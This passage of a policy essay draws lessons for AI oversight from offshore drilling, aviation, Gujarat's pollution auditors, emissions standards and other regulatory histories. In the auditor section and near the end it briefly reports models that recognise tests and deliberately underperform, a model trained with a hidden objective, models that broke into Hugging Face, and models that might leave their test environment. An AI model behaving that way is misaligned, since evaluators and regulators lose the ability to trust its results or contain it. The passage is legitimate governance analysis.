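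The new safety bureau improved slowly. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it still relied on investigation procedures from before the spill. Walter Cruickshank, who worked for offshore regulators for more than 40 years, saw one clear benefit in having a separate bureau. He told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that its head automatically attended the department's regular leadership meetings, whereas safety had previously come up mostly after an accident.

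The separation lasted less than 15 years. No statute had created the three offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*, so Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was able to reunite leasing and safety in July 2026 by signing an order (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Department of the Interior (2026) expects better coordination and promises to keep all existing protections. But the two bureaus had already shrunk from about 1,500 staff to 1,000, and the administration has proposed 874, even though Congress has ordered more lease sales. In August the merged agency's acting head announced a move to Halliburton (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). The oilfield services company was one of three whose mistakes the spill commission had blamed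 for the disaster.

This looks like capture but may fail Carpenter and Moss's last test. In their book, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argued that the old MMS had mostly followed elected politicians' wishes to expand drilling and raise revenue. James Noe, an energy industry lawyer and lobbyist, told Northey and Stevenson that the 2026 merger did not come from industry pressure either. If they are right, a separate safety bureau helps mainly by making it harder for politicians to neglect safety unnoticed.

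The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the AI Safety Institute as the US government's AI testing body in 2025, has both standards and innovation in its name. Mehta (2026) notes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that the change moved the body towards those two goals, and that it has no power to make developers report incidents. A separate AI safety agency would need its own statute and budget, and enough engineers to run difficult tests without borrowing the developers' staff.

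### An investigator that cannot make rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and serious accidents on US railways, roads, pipelines and waterways. Congress created it in 1967 within the Transportation Department and made it fully independent in 1974, because an investigator may have to criticise the department's own decisions. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't write rules, fine companies or ground aircraft. It also doesn't issue licences, so it has no earlier approvals of its own to defend.

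The National Transportation Safety Board counts more than four in five of its recommendations as accepted. The rest can take decades. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that stop a train when the driver misses a signal. Railways resisted the cost, and Congress didn't require the systems until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people. The railways finished installing them in 2020. Between 1969 and 2020, the board investigated about 150 accidents that such systems could have prevented, and more than 300 people died in them.

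The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It lets the manufacturer and the airline help gather facts about a crash because they know the aircraft best, though it excludes them from the final analysis. A RAND study warned in 2000 that these companies often expect to be sued over the same crash, which gives them a reason to steer the investigation.

An AI board of this kind would need the legal power to demand a developer's logs and a preserved copy of the model after an incident. METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI invited it. The board could begin with a fairly small staff, since it would study a few failures instead of testing every model.

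### When the company certifies itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all of the work itself. The FAA used to appoint the manufacturers' employees individually, but from 2009 it let Boeing choose and manage the Boeing employees who did this work.

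The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for showing that the 737 MAX met safety rules to Boeing's employees. By November 2016 they were handling 79 of 91. A new feature called MCAS automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. The system relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings set it off in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

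A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of some safety problems and not told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. FAA officials also accepted Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds, so delegation was not the only cause.

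Weeks before the first crash, Congress had passed a law that encouraged more delegation, as the industry wanted. Congress reversed course in 2020, requiring the FAA to approve the company employees who act for it and to review critical new features before delegating their certification. The FAA still delegates because it lacks the staff to do all the work itself.

Developers' employees already do most of the testing of frontier models, so an AI regulator would have to delegate some of the work to them at first. It would need enough expert staff to handle the newest and most dangerous questions itself. It would also have to make developers report important changes after an assessment, since further training can make a model more capable, just as Boeing's redesign made MCAS more powerful.

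### The Gujarat experiment

Outside auditors seem safer than a company's own employees, but they have a conflict of interest because they also need customers. New York garages that test vehicle emissions became more lenient when they had competitors nearby. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

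Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had needed a yearly environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their measurements to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their licences every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licences for false reports. Despite these safeguards, the factories, auditors and regulator all thought the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing measurements.

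The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
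4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their measurements matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
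|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Independent checks for airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the independent checks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Many auditors had chosen numbers just below the limit, perhaps because a spotless result would have looked suspicious. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

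Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new rules. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, not better auditors joining the new system.

Factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, than those in the old one, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories just over the limit therefore had little to fear from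 an honest audit.

The pollution result is less certain than the honesty result because a few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300.

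The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the factories received them all together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay helped. Two years may also have been too short to reveal some problems, such as eventual collusion between the auditors and the colleges checking their work. Gujarat nevertheless adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

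### Could AI evaluators work the same way?

Gujarat could revoke its auditors' licences, but many of them still filed false reports. So licensing AI evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes, would not be enough if developers could still choose and pay them, as Illinois's law allows. Anthropic's draft would offer even less protection because evaluators would certify themselves.

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge frontier developers a fee and pay evaluators from the proceeds, without needing more experts.

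Random assignment would be harder in AI because few organisations can test a frontier model, and some of them already work for the developers. A regulator could still rotate them among developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive, as it would be in AI. The developer should be able to veto an evaluator only for a specific reason, such as a security risk.

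Repeat checks have an advantage in AI because a second team can test an exact copy of the same model, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. However, the Gujarat engineers had standard ways of measuring pollution, while AI evaluators often disagree about how to measure a danger. Two teams could also get the same wrong answer, especially since some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Paying evaluators for agreeing with each other might then encourage them to use the same weak method.

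A regulator could instead plant a known flaw in a model and see which evaluators find it. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, but the fourth, which could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

That result also shows why independence is of little use without access. Mehta proposes measuring the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, multiplying each hour by weights for the tester's independence and access, and adding up the results. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, while ordinary access through the developer's interface has a weight of 0.2. A fully independent team that spent 1,000 hours with ordinary access would score 200. A company team with full access would score 300 for the same hours if its independence had a weight of 0.3. Mehta calls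 the access weights placeholders, and the 0.3 is invented for this example, but the comparison shows how a developer could weaken an independent evaluation by restricting access.

Finally, honest reports would need to lead to action. A regulator that only collected test results, or acted only in the most extreme cases, might learn a lot about frontier models without making most of them safer.

### Paying someone to argue for the public

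Even an honest regulator can hear mostly from one side. When an American electricity company asks a state commission for a price increase, it sends lawyers and accountants. Each household has only a few dollars a month at stake, so households don't organise to oppose it, which is Olson's problem of large groups. Most US states therefore fund a consumer advocate, an official who can question the company's experts, present evidence and appeal against the decision. In many states, a small charge on utilities or their customers pays for the office.

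Stephen Littlechild, once Britain's electricity regulator, studied roughly 25 years of work by Florida's consumer advocate. Settlements that the advocate negotiated with utilities accounted for about three quarters of the rate reductions. Regulators might have ordered some of those cuts anyway, so this share doesn't measure what the advocate added. The office's influence also depends on having a formal hearing to take part in, and an advocate whose job is to keep bills low may oppose spending on safety.

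An AI safety advocate would need the right to see confidential test results and the money to hire people who understood them. The advocate would also need a decision to contest. California's SB 53, for example, provides no hearing where an advocate could object before a company releases a model.

### What independence costs

The spill commission told the House Natural Resources Committee that offshore overseers needed both political autonomy and technical expertise, and the two often conflict. An agency that refuses to hire from industry will struggle to find experts, especially in AI, where most new PhDs join companies, but one that hires freely may employ people who hope to go back. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, partly by paying more than the civil service normally does. A waiting period before they could return to a developer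 would reduce the conflict of interest, but the institute would probably have to pay them even more to accept it.

Independence also makes it harder for voters to correct a regulator's mistakes. An agency responsible only for safety gets blamed when a reactor melts down, but rarely when excessive caution stops a useful reactor from being built. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The following year President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and dismissed one of its commissioners and the vice-chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. A president who can remove officials can make a stubborn agency respond to an election, but can also punish an agency that finds fault with a favoured company. An AI law could reduce the risk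 of both uncorrected mistakes and political punishment by letting elected politicians set the acceptable level of risk while barring them from choosing the evaluator or changing test results.

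## What has forced outdated rules to change?

Even a regulator that resists industry pressure may have to enforce an outdated law. Companies that have adapted to an old rule tend to defend it, and few other people pay attention to it, so legislators rarely revise it unless something forces them to.

### Why stable countries slow down

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Mancur Olson extended his theory of group size from single industries to whole countries. He argued that lobbies form more readily to seek special favours than to promote economic growth. A group that campaigns for faster growth pays the full cost of its campaign but shares the benefit with everyone, whereas a group that wins a tariff on competing goods keeps most of the gain while other people bear most of the cost. Even small groups take years to organise, so a country accumulates more of these lobbies the longer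 it stays stable. They slow its adoption of new technology and keep money and workers in declining industries, an effect Olson called institutional sclerosis.

Olson expected a group to behave better if it made up a large part of society. Suppose a favour is worth $10 million to a group and costs the country $100 million. A group that bears 1 per cent of the cost loses $1 million and still gains $9 million overall. A group that bears 20 per cent loses $20 million, so it has no reason to ask for the favour. On safety, AI developers are probably closer to the first case, because most of the harm from an accident could fall on other people.

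Olson's best-known evidence is the recovery of West Germany and Japan. Dictatorship, defeat and Allied occupation had broken up many of their unions, cartels and trade associations, while Britain had kept its own. From 1950 to 1973 the West German economy grew by about 6 per cent a year and the Japanese by about 9 per cent, against 3 per cent in Britain. But both countries were also rebuilding bombed factories and copying American technology, and either activity would have produced fast growth for a while even if all those groups had survived.

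Olson also compared American states by age. He counted the age of the former Confederate states from the end of the Civil War, on the theory that defeat had rebuilt their institutions. Older states had more union members and slower growth. This test has a similar weakness, since many southern states were poor and had more room to catch up. Union membership is also a poor measure of how well businesses had organised.

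In *Explaining the Rain*, Heckelman (2007) reviewed more than 50 later works on the theory. They generally supported it, and case studies of single countries did so about as often as statistical tests. Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies directly tested whether stable societies accumulate more interest groups. Most compared stability with economic growth instead. The evidence is therefore thinnest on whether interest groups accumulate, which is the step that matters most here, and none of it measures whether safety rules become outdated.

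Olson's theory predicts that growth is strongest after an upheaval, provided that people expect stability to follow. Upheaval is too drastic a way to update something like a chemicals law, but legislators have tried several milder ways to make revision routine.

### Laws that expire

A *sunset clause* ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Texas has applied these clauses to most state agencies since 1977, usually on a 12-year cycle. A commission made up mainly of legislators reviews each agency before its end date and recommends whether to keep, change or close it.

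The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led the state to abolish 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it moved or merged. About one review in six therefore ended an agency, and only one in fourteen did so without moving its work elsewhere. Most reviews aim to change an agency rather than close it, so closures are a poor measure of success. The legislature adopts about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations. These are the commission's own figures, and they don't show how many of the changes would have happened without the reviews.

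Other states were less persistent. About 36 had adopted sunset laws by the early 1980s, but the political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that roughly a third had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews take up a lot of legislators' time, and the agencies usually survive.

Expiry also gives lobbyists a regular chance to weaken a rule. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017) calls removing unnecessary or burdensome regulation a hallmark of the process. That may be sensible for many occupational licences, but it shows that the reviews tend to loosen rules. Politicians can also use a renewal as leverage. The Texas Comptroller recounts that the state needed a special session in 2009 because a bill to continue its transport department had failed. In 2017 the lieutenant governor held up the renewal of several agencies, including the one that licenses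 doctors, to force a special session on unrelated bills.

A federal safety programme with an expiry date can lapse because of one senator. From 2007 the government required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The programme was due to expire in July 2023, and the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, so the programme lapsed, and about 3,200 sites no longer had to follow its security rules. If the law had been permanent, Paul would have needed majorities in both houses to repeal it.

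Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy usually survives. A sunset clause gives the advantage to whoever wants the rule to end. This makes it dangerous for a safety duty but useful for a limit on future regulation, such as the three-year ban on state rules in the Great American AI Act. It would also suit an exemption for existing products, like the one in the Toxic Substances Control Act. A duty to test AI models could instead have a compulsory review date and remain in force until legislators replaced it.

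### A deadline that nobody could yet meet

A *technology-forcing standard* requires performance beyond what existing technology can deliver. For example, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from new cars by 90 per cent by 1975, and nitrogen oxide emissions by 90 per cent by 1976, although they did not yet know how to do it.

Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that carmakers worked on the technology while lobbying against the deadline. The law let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. He refused their first request, but an appeals court sent the case back to him, and in April 1973 he granted the extra year and set weaker interim limits. Congress allowed further delays. According to a 1975 entry in the Congressional Record, research by then left little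 doubt that carmakers could meet the original standards.

One useful effect of the requests for delay was that companies had to explain in public what they could and could not build. The antitrust settlement of 1969 had stopped them from sharing research on emissions, which left what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an "information vacuum". Between 1972 and 1975, the EPA assessed the technology and held hearings to decide whether each delay was justified.

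The deadline slipped by about six years, but the cars became much cleaner. The EPA's *Milestones in Mobile Source Air Pollution Control and Regulations* dates the first catalytic converters to 1975 and full compliance with the amended standards to 1981. In the early 1950s a typical new car emitted nearly 13 grams of hydrocarbons and 87 grams of carbon monoxide a mile. The new limits were 0.41 and 3.4 grams, both more than 95 per cent lower. However, carmakers won a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides, 1 gram a mile instead of 0.4.

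The same companies held off the airbag for 14 years. Gerard and Lave attributed the difference to who could grant a delay. The safety regulator could postpone its own airbag rule, whereas carmakers who wanted a long delay on emissions had to persuade Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, doubt this is the whole explanation, because it assumes suitable technology was ready in both cases. They argue that a fair comparison must examine how carmakers and their suppliers developed each device. With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effects of politics from those of engineering.

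An AI law could similarly give developers, say, three years to show that they can detect and stop a model that leaves its test environment. But Congress had an advantage in 1970 because anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's emissions in grams per mile. Regulators have no equally settled measure of how well a developer contains its models, so they might have to develop a test before setting a target.

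### One state that may go further

By the mid-1960s carmakers feared that every state would set a different emissions rule. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars, but let California apply for a waiver to go further than federal law. California had started controlling car pollution a decade before the federal government, and one of its senators told Congress that the state would act as a "testing agent" for the whole country.

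In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's standards, but they had to copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Companies therefore faced at most two sets of rules. According to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia), the EPA granted more than 100 waivers and fully refused only one, and by May 2025, 17 other states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. According to the same source, states that followed California accounted for about 40 per cent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

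Federal rules often followed California's. The first federal emission standards borrowed heavily from the state's, and California required on-board diagnostic equipment two years before Congress did. In the late 1990s, carmakers agreed to sell cleaner cars nationally than federal law required. In return, as Lee and colleagues explain, the EPA promised them stable rules that matched California's more closely. This history is some of the best evidence that a jurisdiction free to set stricter rules can keep a national safety rule from becoming outdated.

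The arrangement lasted for more than half a century before it came under serious attack. In February 2025 the EPA relabelled three of California's waivers as federal "rules", which the Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's adviser on procedure both said that the Act did not cover waivers. Congress cancelled the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* that Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from the state's rules, which would have ended sales of new petrol cars after 2035.

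The 1996 Act also stops an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it, so a future president who supported California could not simply restore the waivers.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009. If Congress cancels these too, carmakers will face no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from exhausts, according to Guillén's *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* (2026). On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the EPA to undo the submission while the case continues. California and ten other states are suing separately over the three waivers that Congress cancelled in 2025. The judge in that case said in February 2026 that some of their claims faced "a significant challenge", according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. In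 July an appeals court allowed groups representing carmakers and dealers to join the case to defend the cancellations, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

Congress could copy this design for AI by letting one state exceed the federal standard and letting other states adopt that state's rules word for word. Developers would get most of the uniformity they want. California is the obvious candidate because several frontier developers have their headquarters there, although that also gives them more influence over its politics. California needed a federal waiver for each new standard, and its opponents attacked those waivers. Congress could avoid this problem by letting the state's AI rules take effect without a waiver. Opponents would then have no waivers to cancel and would have to amend the law itself.

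### Letting the best product set the standard

Congress had to pass a new law each time it wanted to replace the 1970 emissions targets. Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, instead takes its targets for energy efficiency from products already on sale:

1. Officials find the most efficient product in a category, such as refrigerators of a certain size.
2. They set a target at or slightly beyond that level, usually for between three and ten years later.
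3. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across everything it sells in the category.
4. After the target year, officials look for the new best product and start again.

For example, suppose the most efficient refrigerator uses 350 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, and officials set a target of 336. In the target year, 60 per cent of the refrigerators one manufacturer sells use 320 and the other 40 per cent use 370. The average is 0.6 × 320 + 0.4 × 370, or 340, so the manufacturer misses the target. If it raises the efficient model's share to 70 per cent, the average falls to 335 and it meets the target. By then a competitor may be selling a refrigerator that uses 290, and officials will base the next target on that model.

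According to official figures, Japanese refrigerators became 55 per cent more efficient between 1998 and 2004, while the government had expected about 30 per cent. This could mean the programme worked very well or the targets were too easy. Some of the improvement would have happened without the programme. Japan had to revise its refrigerator test in 2006 because the old one showed far less electricity use than refrigerators actually used in homes.

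For AI, a regulator could take the best result on a safety test and give every developer two years to match it. Gray Swan's cheating tests found wide gaps between models, so such a rule could lead to large improvements. But the refrigerator figures are a reason to worry that developers could train their models just to pass the test.

Such a rule would also give a developer a reason to hide a costly safeguard. Refrigerator makers had a reason not to hide their improvements, because customers pay for refrigerators that lower their electricity bills. Where customers don't value a safeguard, the regulator would need to reward the developer that introduces it, perhaps by giving the developer more time to comply with other rules. Competitors might also agree not to improve, as the German carmakers did with their AdBlue tanks.

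### Voting on the whole list

Some reforms fail even though most legislators would accept them, because each one hurts a particular place whose representative fights hard to stop it. Closing American military bases was one such reform. In 1977 Congress made closures so slow and cumbersome that the Pentagon did not close another major base for about a decade.

Starting in 1988, Congress had independent commissions choose which military bases to close. Under the version it adopted in 1990, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures and the commission revised it. The president then had to accept or reject the entire list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against all of them within 45 days. A representative could therefore vote to save a local base only by voting to keep every other base on the list open too.

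Five rounds between 1988 and 2005 closed more than 350 military installations, and Congress never rejected a list of proposed closures. The 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out, while the Pentagon had expected $21 billion. Congress had to authorise each new series of rounds, and in the 2010s it repeatedly refused the Pentagon's requests for another.

A similar commission could review AI law every two years and propose a single package of new thresholds, definitions and audit requirements, which would take effect unless Congress voted it down. It would work best against companies that each want a different exemption. It would be much less useful if the five largest developers all opposed the same package. The Pentagon never faced that kind of united opposition to base closures, because no lobby wanted every base to stay open. Developers would also try to influence who sat on the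 commission.

### Closing the agency

Protected industries can lose their protection, as U.S. airlines did. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled their routes and fares and kept out new national carriers. Congress voted in 1978 to phase out the board's powers, and it closed at the end of 1984.

US airline regulation changed partly because California and Texas had shown an alternative. The Civil Aeronautics Board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state, and in those two states such airlines charged roughly half as much as the carriers the board regulated did for similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised the comparison at hearings in 1975. In 1977 the economist Alfred Kahn became the board's chairman and started loosening its controls.

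The airlines were also getting less from their protection than we might expect from Stigler's theory. They could not compete on price, so they added flights instead, and many planes flew about half empty. This is the rent dissipation that Cowgill and colleagues describe, except that the airlines wasted their gains on extra service instead of cutting fares. Most of them still opposed deregulation, but United, the largest, supported it.

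Congress could close the board without changing how safety was regulated, because the Federal Aviation Administration had been responsible for safety since 1958. The fatal accident rate fell both before and after deregulation. That is evidence against the fear that airlines would neglect maintenance under competition, but it doesn't show that abolishing an economic regulator improves safety rules.

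If Congress ever creates an agency to license AI developers, it would be wise to put safety testing outside that agency from the start. If the licences turned out mainly to protect incumbents, legislators could then abolish them without ending the testing.

### Disasters and lawsuits

Many safety laws passed only after people had died. A bill to strengthen American drug regulation had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law did not require the company to test the medicine for safety. Congress passed the bill in June 1938.

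The bill's supporters had spent four years drafting and defending it, so it was ready when the public became angry. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, by contrast, Congress passed no major new law on drilling safety, so the Interior Department could later reverse part of its own reform.

Relying on disasters is also a bad way to keep rules up to date. People are harmed before the rules change, and legislators tend to address the last accident rather than prevent a different one. This is especially risky for AI if the first serious accident could be very large or irreversible. Smaller incidents may also prompt some changes. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face, but Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law in response.

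People can sue to force a revision without waiting for deaths. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the EPA when it fails to do something the law requires. An environmental group used this power to make the agency limit lead in the air. The group won on appeal in 1976, and the EPA issued the limit two years later. Insurers likewise revived the airbag rule by winning in the Supreme Court. But companies can sue too, and the 1991 ruling against the asbestos ban discouraged the EPA from using its main power over existing chemicals for 25 years.

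If an AI law requires an agency to decide by a certain date whether to update a standard, a court can order the agency to decide, but usually can't dictate the decision. Nobody can do much about an agency that doesn't update a standard when the law only says that it *may*.

| Design | What triggers revision | Who can block it | Does the evidence concern safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | An expiry date | Whoever can stop or delay renewal controls the outcome | Partly; one lapsed programme protected chemical plants |
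| Technology-forcing deadline | A date in the law | Congress, or an agency with the power to grant delays | Yes, on car pollution |
| Leading state | A stricter state rule that others can copy | The federal government, by refusing or cancelling permission | Yes, on car pollution |
| Top Runner | A better product on the market | Companies that hold back improvements; officials who set easy targets | No, energy efficiency |
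| All-or-nothing vote | A commission's list | The president, or Congress by rejecting the whole list | No, military bases |
| Abolition | A vote to close the agency | Congress, or an industry that still values its protection | Only indirectly; air safety did not get worse |
| Disaster | Public anger | Legislators who wait until attention fades | Yes, on medicines and many other products |
| Lawsuit | A missed legal duty | Courts, or a law that imposes no clear duty | Yes, in both directions |

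A legislature must first adopt nearly all of these designs, and the companies that would lose from revision can oppose that too. It can help to adopt a procedure before anyone knows whom it will hurt. Congress agreed to the base-closing procedure before its members knew which bases would be on the list, and many of them would probably have voted against it afterwards. AI developers know much more about which rules would hurt them today than about which ones will hurt them in 2030, so they may more readily accept a procedure for tightening the rules later than a strict rule now, at least until one of them is confident of staying ahead.
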